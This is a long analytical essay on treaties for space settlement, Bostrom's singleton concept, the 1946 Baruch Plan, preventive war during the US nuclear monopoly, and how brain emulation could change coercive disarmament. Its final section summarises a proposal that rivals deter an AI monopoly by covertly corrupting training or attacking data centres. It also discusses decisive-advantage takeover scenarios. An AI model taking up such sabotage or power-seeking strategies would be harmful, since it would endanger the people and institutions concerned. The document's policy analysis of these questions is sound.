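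Sandberg doubts that the total waste would be large. Settlers could send probes straight from one region to distant galaxies, which would take only a few generations and leave much less time for selection. Dust and radiation also limit useful speeds. A single solar system could supply a much slower launch. Sandberg calculates that even a launch at the extreme speeds where the universe's background radiation begins to interfere with a probe would need material from a volume only 464 times wider, or at most about a hundred million solar systems out of 10²² stars. The exception is a race in which both sides have reached the top speed and launch ever more probes in the hope that one of theirs arrives first.

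Which account applies depends on how settlers travel. The burning of resources that Hanson describes would have time to spread if independent colonies made many short hops, but not if settlers made a few long jumps. An agreement could therefore achieve a lot by limiting how many times a colony may launch further ships. Early conflict would be wasteful in either case if Sandberg is right that most of the value of cosmic resources comes from using them in the very distant future. He thinks using them too early could waste all but one part in 10³⁰.

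### Enforcers aboard every ship

Each power could punish a violation within days inside the solar system, but not between stars. Suppose a colony 100 light-years from home breaks an agreed limit of 0.9 of light speed and sends a ship further out at 0.99. People at home see the launch a hundred years later, when the ship is 199 light-years away. If they immediately send a police ship at 0.999 of light speed, it will need about 22,000 years to catch up.

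Hanson made the same point in a 1998 email exchange with Wei Dai about his paper. Because ungoverned settlers already travel as fast as they can sustain, the resources needed to catch someone who gets ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai replied that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. Sandberg likewise concludes that coordination cannot be enforced over large distances, so settlers need good ground rules before they lose contact.

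An extension of Shulman's joint inspection teams would send emulated envoys from every party to the treaty on each expedition to enforce it. The envoys would travel as saved states, which add almost no weight. The ship's computer would start them before any settlers, and they would control the colony's launch equipment. No further ship could leave without their approval, and each one that did would carry fresh copies of the same envoys. Nobody would have to chase violators, because the envoys could prevent forbidden launches.

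Much would depend on the envoys' voting rule. If every decision had to be unanimous, one party's envoys could block the whole colony's decisions until the others met their demands. If a majority could decide, two parties' envoys could combine to take the third party's share, and any help would be a century or more away. A better rule might let settlers act without a vote on anything the treaty already allows, and require unanimity for anything that changes the division.

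The envoys would also need to keep their purpose for far longer than any human institution has. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Emulations could preserve a founder's whole mind for later officials to consult. If an institution stores several copies of its records, the chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies.

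Accurate storage doesn't stop minds from changing as they learn. For difficult decisions, Finnveden and colleagues propose starting fresh copies from the original saved state, describing the situation to each copy in a different way, and having them discuss it. They propose majority votes to deal with random drift. If each of eleven envoys had an independent 10 per cent chance of drifting, the chance that at least six had drifted would be about 0.03 per cent. But a vote would not detect drift that all the copies of one mind shared.

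*AGI and Lock-in* also assumes an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance. Envoys would need this dominance separately at every colony. They would have it on arrival, when they controlled the only machines, but settlers might later outnumber them and build their own factories. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about institutions that stay on Earth for millions of years, since these could survive by preventing change altogether, which a spreading civilization cannot do. They give separate waves of settlement by independent groups as an example of an event that might make global coordination permanently impossible.

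A single expedition without envoys could defeat the scheme. Its settlers could ignore the agreed pace, and under Hanson's selection process their descendants would take over the frontier. The treaty would have to cover every launch from the beginning, while ships were still leaving from places the parties could watch. The parties might also overtake a secret launch if they pooled their resources, since Sandberg finds that the richer group wins an open race. He assumes that a star's holders can keep it because they could destroy its resources before an invader seized them. If he is right, the parties might only need to reach the stars before the secret expedition does.

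### When the treaty is a singleton

Two powers are not a singleton in Bostrom's sense if they keep their own armies and respect a border because each would lose more from war than it could gain. Either can leave the deal, and no agency has authority over them. Regular transfers from a faster-growing power to a slower one don't change this, because the transfers depend on the slower power's ability to fight.

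If envoys can block any launch at any colony and no party can overrule them, however, they control the division of territory and meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even if the parties keep their own laws and governments. Finnveden and colleagues describe how rivals could agree to this by jointly designing AI systems that represent their shared interests and giving those systems enough military power to enforce the compromise. This would remove the reason for preventive war in Fearon's model, because the rising power could no longer use its strength to demand more. Several powers would also survive only under an authority that none of them could later overrule.

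Distance makes the definition of a singleton harder to apply. Envoys at stars a thousand light-years apart cannot consult each other, so no single body decides for both. Bostrom's example of a universal moral code suggests that they could still form one singleton if they followed the same text closely enough to act in a coordinated way. If they came to interpret it differently, they would become many local authorities with a common origin.

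Amendments would show which of these had happened. Near home, the founding powers could agree on a change and see it carried out within days. A colony a thousand light-years away would receive it a thousand years later, and the envoys there would have to decide whether the message was genuine and whether it came from the same governments that had appointed them.

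## The case for one shared world authority, from the Baruch Plan onward

Envoys who can block any launch and cannot be overruled by any government already amount to a common authority over space. Some writers think the powers should set up such an authority deliberately, long before anyone leaves the solar system, because separate governments cannot solve certain problems. The United States proposed one for atomic energy in 1946, in the Baruch Plan. The plan failed, but the people who wrote and criticized it worked through many of the questions that an authority over emulations would raise.

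### Problems for a divided world

In his 2005 note on singletons, Bostrom names four problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races are costly even without war, and could end in extinction. A race into space could burn up the cosmic commons, as in Hanson's model. A single state, group or person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. Finally, evolution might lead to a world that nobody would have chosen.

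In his argument from inequality, Bostrom compares two singletons, because whoever gained such a lead might well form one. He thinks that a singleton created in advance could share the benefits more equally than one created by the winner.

The argument from evolution depends most on emulation. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines emulations that can rent mental abilities from one another. One emulation hires a module to do its arithmetic, then others for language and for running its personal life. Emulations that insist on doing everything themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, lose out over time to more efficient competitors. Eventually there might be a rich and complex economy of modules with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

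In his other scenario, minds stay conscious, but the ones that multiply do only dull, repetitive work. Humour, love, music and sport die out because they no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom thinks the past gives little reassurance. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, and the population has grown slowly because people want few children and take years to raise them. Copying would remove both limits. If an emulation and all its copies each copied themselves once a day, there would be about a billion of them after thirty days. A welfare programme that guaranteed each of them an income would soon go bankrupt. Moving into space would not help for long, because even settlers travelling at the speed of light would gain resources much more slowly than a population of copies can grow.

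Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as ways of showing off. Much display in nature, such as the peacock's tail, serves sexual selection, which emulations would not need. They could also prove their abilities with less effort by hiring an auditor to inspect their minds. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, such as destroying one's own wealth to impress a rival.

### Why a single power could not stop it

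A government could try to prevent such competitors from arising by checking every copy against the original. That might not be enough, because minds also change as they learn, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Bostrom therefore prefers to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize what he calls eudaemonic agents, conscious beings who still enjoy the things that make life worthwhile.

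He gives three reasons why a free market would not protect them on its own. More productive agents might rob them or influence the laws. Their own values, or those of their descendants, might change. And if a million people want eudaemonic life to exist in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay for it.

A government that taxed and subsidized in this way would fall behind rivals that did not. Suppose two powers begin with equal output. One doubles its output every four weeks, while the other pays for the subsidies and doubles its output every five weeks. After a year the second power produces about 14 per cent of their combined output, and after two years less than 3 per cent. It might foresee this and abandon the policy long before then. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, since it would have no rivals to overtake it.

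This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a possible singleton. Several powers could agree on a minimum tax on outsourcing and let joint inspection teams check that everyone collected it. If nobody could leave or cheat, the arrangement would probably meet his definition, even though the powers kept their own governments. His argument shows that the rule must cover everyone, but not how much else the powers need to share.

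A treaty that fixed each power's share of space would also reduce the damage. Bostrom thinks it would be a disaster even if eudaemonic agents survived but became a smaller part of the population, because others would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. With fixed shares, a slower power would keep its galaxies however fast its rival grew. But the border would have to hold against a rival that might become thousands of times richer.

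This argument is conditional, and Bostrom sees no strong reason to assume either that evolution is heading in this direction or that it isn't. He adds that even if only a singleton could prevent the disaster, whether to promote one now would be a separate question, because doing so might increase other risks.

### All the eggs in one basket

He worries most about a bad singleton. When one state among many turns bad, the others limit the harm. They may overtake it economically, invade it or take in people who leave. Their inventions spread into it, and their success gives reformers something to copy. If a single world government turns bad, there is no other country to flee to or be rescued by.

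Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep different societies within it. This would preserve some of the benefits of having separate countries, since a region with a failing economy could copy a more successful neighbor, and its people could move there. But this arrangement would protect people only from bad regional governments. If the central authority went wrong, it would still rule every region and could end the diversity at any time.

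A singleton might also add bureaucracy whose burdens outweigh the benefits of coordination. Creating one by force would be dangerous if other powers could fight back. An authority created by agreement avoids that danger, which is one reason the Baruch Plan of 1946 still attracts interest.

### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee enlisted five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body that ran dams and power stations. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and three business executives. About seven weeks later they submitted a plan, which *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues,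 1946) describes as "a place to begin". Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants unanimously reject relying solely on a ban on atomic weapons checked by inspectors, which was the first approach they considered. Peaceful and military work share much of the process from mining to making a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with its materials. They would also need to know as much as the people running the plants, because they couldn't search for a process they had never heard of.

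They expected the human difficulties to be even worse. Inspecting one diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, might take 300 people. Able scientists would not want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith. The inspectors would be foreigners with special privileges who questioned people of every rank, kept track of scientists and saw industrial secrets. Governments would bribe or threaten some inspectors, or be accused of it. Nations would also suspect one another, which would give them a reason to start secret programmes.

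The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, and run the mines, the refineries and the plants that could make bomb material. It would also research explosives, so that no government could discover a new method first. Nations and companies could still run small reactors under licence, with fuel that the consultants believed could be "denatured", or made unusable for bombs.

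The main advantage of ownership was that it would make cheating easier to detect. An inspector who found a mine not run by the Authority would know it was a violation, without having to work out whether the uranium was going to power stations or weapons. The consultants also hoped that scientists would want to work for the Authority because it would do research as well as policing. Its engineers would learn what national laboratories were doing by working with them.

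The Authority would be too weak to defend its plants against the country they stood in, so the consultants wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations. A government that seized the ones on its territory would alert everyone else, and its rivals would have similar plants of their own. The consultants estimated that the government would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

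The Authority would not have been a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it would have controlled only one technology, with no army or power to tax, and a strong member could have broken it up.

The United States would have given up its monopoly gradually, and would not have had to stop making bombs at the start. Control of raw materials would have come first, then control of the production plants, with research on explosives near the end. The consultants thought the monopoly would disappear within five to twenty years anyway. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the first talks might shorten a rival's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

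### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) kept the Authority but added penalties, which the consultants had deliberately not discussed. Baruch wanted fixed punishments for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after an adequate system of control was operating.

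Baruch also wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could block a punishment, including one against itself. He feared that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving no time for a long debate. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that the speech was warmly received, though some delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

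*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out two further changes. Baruch left mining and refining largely to private industry and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The survey would have made the Soviet Union reveal secrets before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have abandoned the process partway through without losing much.

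Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal under which governments would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. According to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, they would also have six months to pass laws punishing violators. Each nation would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered that earlier bans had failed. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports that he cited the 1925 protocol against gas and bacterial warfare, after which the major states had continued research and built up large stocks.

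Gromyko formally rejected the American plan on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which takes the Soviet side's perspective, stresses that the Authority would have decided matters by majority vote and that the United States could count on a majority. The commission's vote on 30 December supports this. It approved the essential principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the abstentions effectively killed it.

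### Why the plan failed

The veto, the most visible disagreement, probably mattered less than it seemed to. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war, and a government ready to fight did not need a Security Council vote. Baruch may therefore have spent much of his bargaining effort on a rule with little practical value.

The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle, because each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspection while the United States still had its bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy them before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

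It is also doubtful that either government still wanted an agreement. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had given up hope by mid-1946, and both sides kept negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government also hoped to learn about the American programme. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov, his foreign minister, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Both countries worked on weapons throughout, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

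Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. If so, better inspectors or a cleverer schedule would not have saved it. But they warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

The plan also had a technical flaw, though it never got far enough for the flaw to show in practice. Zaidi and Dafoe note that fuel cannot be denatured in the way the consultants imagined. The reactors the consultants expected to leave safely in national hands would have needed much closer supervision, so the Authority would have had to intrude more or own more facilities.

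Supporters of a shared authority can take some encouragement from the same history. The United States, which had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, officially proposed giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to fear of the bomb and partly to the recent war, which had made radical ideas respectable. Prominent scientists also campaigned for the plan. Brain emulation might cause similar alarm, but there may be no event like Hiroshima to make the danger obvious beforehand.

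### What later bodies took over

The commission was dissolved in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957. The Agency inspects civilian nuclear work and helps countries use atomic energy peacefully, but it does not own the world's uranium or run its reactors. Its founders kept roughly the inspection part of the 1946 plan, which the consultants had considered inadequate alone. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the consultants would have predicted. But alliances and pressure from the great powers also helped limit the spread, and those powers kept their own bombs, so the Agency's record is weak evidence on whether inspection could disarm rivals.

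Intelsat, founded in 1964, came closer to common ownership. Its members jointly owned and ran a network of communications satellites, and each member's vote depended on its investment. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes, and this initial control made it easier for it to share its technology. Later rules limited any member to 40 per cent. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped to set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks can coexist without much danger, but a rival emulation programme outside the authority would defeat the authority's purpose.

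Recent proposals for artificial intelligence divide along similar lines. In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested Intelsat as a possible model for an international project to build AGI, which would centralize development. The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted the same year would instead centralize permission for large training runs and the monitoring of chips, without requiring a world body to build the systems.

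Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), which also considers advanced AI, draws the lesson from 1946 that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Later nuclear history supports this, at least as a judgement about which agreements governments will sign.

### An authority over emulation

An emulation version of the 1946 plan would have to control the brain scanners, the large computers, and the templates and saved states.

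The authority would need to control computers more urgently than scanners, even though scanners would be rare and specialised at first and so look like the closest match to uranium mines. Once a single template exists, its owner can make a billion copies without scanning anyone else. The authority would run the largest computers itself and license smaller ones, as the consultants would have licensed research reactors.

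The first holder would give up its technology in stages. One possible order, based on the 1946 proposals, would begin with a register of chip factories and large computers in every member country, including the first holder's. Joint teams would check all the sites during the same months, to avoid the one-sided survey that Baruch demanded. The authority would then take over the scanners and ban new scans without its approval. Next it would take over the large computers and spread them among the members. The first holder would surrender the templates of its soldiers and weapons designers last, just as the United States would have kept its bombs until late in the process.

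Suppose the first holder has 80 units of computing power and four rivals have 5 each. Over ten months the authority moves 6 units a month out of the first holder's territory and shares them equally among the rivals.

| Month | First holder | Each rival | Four rivals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 62 | 9.5 | 38 |
| 5 | 50 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 8 | 32 | 17 | 68 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

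Until the fifth month, the first holder could cancel the process, seize the computers on its territory and still outmatch all its rivals together. It would be most tempted to stop just before then, and its rivals would know this from the beginning. Smaller steps would not remove the point at which it loses this advantage. By then, the first holder would have to believe that the authority could protect it, which depends on who controls the enforcers. It would also have to prefer sharing to using its lead to disarm the others, as some Americans urged their government to do when only the United States had the bomb.

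The last step would be harder than handing over bombs. Inspectors can count warheads, at least roughly, but no government could prove that it had kept no copy of a template, just as it couldn't with a leader's old snapshots. The authority would have to assume that every member had hidden copies, and it would protect itself by making sure that no member had a hidden computer large enough to run many of them.

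Seizure would also give much less warning than it would have in 1946. A government that took over a computer centre might start its own emulations within hours, whereas a stolen reactor would have taken a year to produce a useful number of bombs. The authority could imitate denatured fuel by building computers that run only software approved by several members. A government that seized them would then have to break this restriction or replace the chips. Nobody knows how long that would take, and the experience with denaturing shows the danger of relying on an untested safeguard.

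### The objections of 1946 with emulated inspectors

Copying emulations would remove several of the consultants' worries about staff. They thought an army of inspectors would exceed "the capacity and the endurance of men". An authority that found one excellent engineer willing to spend a day searching for cheats could start 300 copies of her at every site. None would grow bored, because each would work only one day. With 1,000 sites, 300,000 copies would be on duty at any time. If the world's economy ran 100 million emulations on similar hardware, they would use 0.3 per cent of its computing power.

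Resetting the emulated inspectors would protect trade secrets, and mixed teams would make bribes less useful. Governments would still resent having their citizens and officials questioned, though a team that reads files and watches cameras would need fewer interviews. The consultants' best argument for ownership was that an inspector can recognise a forbidden mine more easily than a misused legal one. That argument would be somewhat weaker, because copies that read every document at a site would be much more likely to discover what the work was for.

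In these respects emulation strengthens the case for treaties between separate powers more than the case for a common owner. An emulated inspector can publish a one-word verdict and forget everything else it saw, but an authority that runs a mine or a computer centre has to retain knowledge of where the site is and how it works.

Two objections remain. First, inspectors who forget everything each evening can't learn about new methods of cheating, so the authority would need researchers who kept their knowledge and updated the inspectors' saved state. Second, those researchers would know more about dangerous uses of emulation than anyone else, and the members could not reset them without erasing the knowledge that made them useful.

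The other is the rivalry that the consultants considered central to the problem. They feared that nations running their own plants would always be a short step from making weapons. The step would be even shorter for a country running its own large computers, which could replace ten million copies of an accountant with ten million copies of a soldier on the same machines in an afternoon. Inspectors might report the change at once, but the other members would have only hours to respond. A common owner of the computers could refuse to load the soldiers.

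## The case that the first holder disarms everyone else

A world authority over emulation could begin only if the first holder gave up its lead. The holder might instead use its lead for coercive disarmament, making its rivals abandon emulation by force or the threat of force before they caught up. If this worked against every rival, the holder would be the only emulation power left and could rule the rest of the world as a singleton.

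The argument that the holder would do this has four premises:

1. The lead is temporary, because rivals have their own scientists and can steal templates.
2. Rivals who catch up will be dangerous.
3. The holder can disarm them now, at a price it can bear.
4. If it waits, it will lose the chance, because rivals with emulations of their own could fight back.

The conclusion also requires that no treaty could remove the danger with less loss. In Fearon's model, this is the case when the balance of power shifts too fast for the parties to bargain.

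The holder of a head start might gain military superiority and never use it. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says a human organisation might hold back because it dislikes risk, is unsure how large its advantage is, or has members who cannot agree. His main example is the United States after 1945.

### The American stockpile

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. The table gives two estimates of the American arsenal, an official one from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and a higher one from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental organisation.

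| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

By either count, the United States had few bombs for most of its monopoly, and hardly anyone knew the number. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control. He said only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

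In 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, released a study of what an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would achieve. According to Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000), the study concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would do little to break people's will to fight, and might strengthen it. The 13 bombs the United States had in 1947 would have been enough for fewer than one in five of those cities.

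The Soviet army was another obstacle. Gentile reports that, according to American studies, the Soviet Union had a considerable advantage in conventional forces over the United States, Britain and France, and could easily overrun much of Western Europe. By 1948, American planners hoped to make a fighting retreat and stop the Soviet army at the Rhine. An American attack would therefore have put Western Europe at risk even though the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb.

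So for most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States probably could not have disarmed the Soviet Union without unbearable losses. Waiting did not clearly reduce its chances. Its arsenal had grown to 299 weapons by 1950, according to the Department of Energy, and the United States may have had its best opportunity just after the monopoly ended, before the Soviet Union had built many weapons.

### Russell's threat and von Neumann's attack

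The philosopher Bertrand Russell was the best-known advocate of using the monopoly. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes him as proposing preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But in public he proposed an ultimatum, in which the West would demand that the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy and go to war if it refused.

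Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes three positions: calling for war unconditionally, favouring an ultimatum one expects the other side to accept, and favouring an ultimatum one expects it to refuse. From 1945 to 1947, Russell publicly favoured an ultimatum that he thought the Soviet Union would probably accept. In a letter of September 1945, he wrote that only an American war and a world empire could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" this.

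He became less hopeful in 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and as the Soviets continued to refuse the Baruch Plan. In March he still supported the ultimatum but gave no opinion on whether it would work. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, but he endorsed the policy anyway. Perkins considers this letter harsh and morally offensive, and finds no other statement like it.

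The philosopher Douglas Lackey objected that a threat is hardly different from an attack if it demands that a country surrender its sovereignty. Perkins replies that Russell wanted the Soviet Union to give up only its right to arm itself and make war, and would have let it remain socialist. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, goes further and rejects the label "preventive war", because Russell meant the threat to prevent a war.

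Whatever Russell intended, a Soviet refusal would have been just as dangerous. He said in 1959 that you cannot threaten "unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Even if the Soviet Union had been 80 per cent likely to accept, his policy would have carried a 20 per cent chance of war. In 1947 he argued that such a war might be short because only one side would have atomic bombs. He probably did not know that the United States had only about a dozen, or a few dozen on the higher estimate.

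Russell's threat would have given the Soviet Union a chance to avoid an attack, but John von Neumann, a mathematician and one of the founders of game theory, reportedly wanted to attack without conditions. He is usually quoted as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blitz traces the remark through two later books to an article in *Life* magazine, so the wording is second-hand.

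### Why the ultimatum never came

American officers prepared for an atomic war in secret. Gentile describes three successive plans: Pincher, drafted in 1946; Broiler, which the Joint Chiefs approved in November 1947; and Crankshaft, from 1948. All three relied on an early air offensive against Soviet industry. Perkins, citing a book by Michio Kaku and Daniel Axelrod, calls Broiler a plan for a surprise attack. Gentile's account supports a weaker claim, that the plans set out how to win a total war and some officers wanted to start one, but preventive war never became official policy.

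Those officers' idea reached President Truman. In December 1947, a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious harm. The Joint Chiefs bracketed the paragraphs containing this recommendation so that Truman would consider them carefully, and told him that the decision was political.

In 1950, General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. In August that year, the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to start "a war to compel cooperation for peace". Truman disagreed, and wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

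The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon, argues that the most important reason for American restraint was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. It adds that Truman would have had to arrange events to make the Soviet Union look like the aggressor. The first large Communist attack across an agreed line came in Korea in June 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended.

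The diplomat George Kennan gave a different reason for patience. He argued that Soviet leaders were in no hurry because they believed communism would win eventually. He also warned that public threats could make it impossible for them to back down without losing prestige, even when backing down was sensible. According to Blitz, Russell never publicly answered Kennan, although this was a direct objection to Russell's ultimatum.

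In April 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb, a central American policy document, NSC-68, also rejected preventive war. NSC-68 argued that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" and that victory would make it difficult to build a satisfactory international order.

The restraint of 1945 to 1949 is hard to interpret because moral and military reasons both favored it. A country that is reluctant to start a war, has 13 bombs and cannot protect its allies will hold back. We can't tell from this period what the same country would have done if it had been certain of winning quickly.

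### What emulation changes

A first holder of emulation might grow strong much faster than the United States did with nuclear weapons. According to official figures, the American nuclear arsenal grew nineteenfold between 1946 and 1949, doubling about every eight and a half months. If an emulation economy doubled every two weeks, which is within the range Shulman considers, it would grow nineteenfold in less than nine weeks.

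Disarming a country also takes people to search it and to stop it from rearming. Russell's plan would have needed inspectors across the Soviet Union, probably against the government's will. A power with emulations could copy inspectors and soldiers by the million, though it would also need cameras, vehicles and robots for them to operate.

Less violent methods might be available too. In 1962, the United States used a naval quarantine to stop Soviet ships delivering missiles to Cuba. The Office of Net Assessment reports that most states in the United Nations debate accepted this as legitimate. But when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, even the United States voted to condemn the attack. One reason the Office gives for the difference is that the quarantine only threatened violence, though it also notes that the world was more sympathetic to the United States in 1962 than to Israel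 in 1981. A holder that disabled its rivals' computers by hacking, or blocked their chip imports, might meet less resistance at home and abroad than one that bombed cities.

A government staffed by loyal copies might also face less domestic opposition to starting a war. Truman had to consider voters and allies, and his air force chief removed a general for publicly advocating preventive war. But copies of officials who opposed it, as Truman did, would still object, so the choice of whom to copy matters here as well.

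Disarming rivals would be harder for the first emulation power than it would have been for the United States between 1945 and 1949. The Soviet Union could then retaliate mainly by invading Europe, but an emulation power's rivals might already have nuclear missiles that could reach its cities.

### Losing nine-tenths of the population

Shulman gives a reason why these missiles might not deter a power made up of emulations. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. If either strikes first, it will completely destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. In a country of self-concerned individuals, each would face a 90 per cent chance of death and regard the war as a disaster.

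The members of a superorganism already accept being deleted and replaced in peacetime, and after a war they could run new copies as soon as they had built new hardware with the spoils. Shulman concludes that they would be much more willing to risk enormous casualties.

The saved states would probably survive retaliation. If the attacker had stored a complete archive at each of 50 sites, and each site had an independent 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance that at least one archive survived would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent.

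Running the archived minds is harder, because retaliation would also destroy computers, power stations and chip factories. If a tenth of the hardware survived and the economy could still double every two weeks, it would recover in about seven weeks. But that growth rate depends on working factories, which would be obvious targets. If the attacker had to rebuild its chip industry first, recovery might take years. The attacker might not gain much from conquest either, because in Shulman's example the first strike destroys the other power.

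Third parties make attacking riskier. If three equal powers exist and one destroys another while losing 90 per cent of its own hardware, the third is then ten times as strong as the attacker and could disarm it. Shulman's example has only two powers, so it leaves this danger out.

An emulation power would probably also have biological citizens, at least at first. If a country had 300 million of them and retaliation killed 90 per cent, 270 million people would die with no saved state to restore them from. Its rivals could hold these people hostage by targeting them. A government could scan its citizens before the war, but few would be likely to volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain.

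Emulated leaders also might not think as Shulman supposes. A copy that accepts deletion at the end of a shift does so because other copies will carry on its projects. A war that destroyed the copy's city, its country's factories and its human relatives would wreck many of those projects. Examiners could test copies on this point before a government relied on them. But leaders who did see the loss as temporary would be dangerous even if they were wrong about the recovery, because they might attack anyway.

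### A lead of a few days

If several powers develop emulations at about the same time and none can disarm the others, one could still gain a decisive strategic advantage later, Bostrom argues in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. He calls this later opportunity a second transition. For example, emulated researchers might invent artificial intelligence that improves itself, and the first power to build it could overtake the rest before they built their own.

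Emulated researchers could work so fast that a short lead might be enough to disarm everyone else. If they think a thousand times faster than humans, a power that is three days ahead has about eight extra years of research time, twice as long as the American nuclear monopoly. Its economic lead would be much smaller, since even if output doubled every two weeks, it would produce only about 16 per cent more than a rival on the same path.

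Bostrom argues, however, that if spies and copying spread discoveries as quickly as researchers make them, a lead of a few days gives no special advantage. The advantage then depends on how quickly the second transition happens compared with everything else at the time. A breakthrough that takes an hour is very hard to counter if rivals need a week to steal it, but not if they need ten minutes.

He also suggests that powers would be more likely to use an advantage gained in this way, partly because they would have better advice about their options than Truman had. But better advice could also make them less likely to use it, since it might give them a clearer picture of what a war would destroy.

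### Rivals who strike first

Rivals can make the same argument about the leader. They can see that its lead may soon be too large to overcome, and that they can damage its programme now but will lose the chance if they wait. A leader planning to disarm everyone would therefore have to expect sabotage before it was ready.

Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument about AI in the same 2025 paper. They argue that if one state seems about to gain a monopoly on superintelligent AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, because they would feel threatened whether the project succeeded or its makers lost control of the AI. Any state that expects this has reason not to try. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

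Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating measures. Rivals would begin by spying, then secretly tamper with the AI's training so that it performed poorly. If that failed, they could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it or widen the conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, because construction could take three to five times as long and spies and hackers could still get in. They believe the leading AI powers already deter each other in this way.

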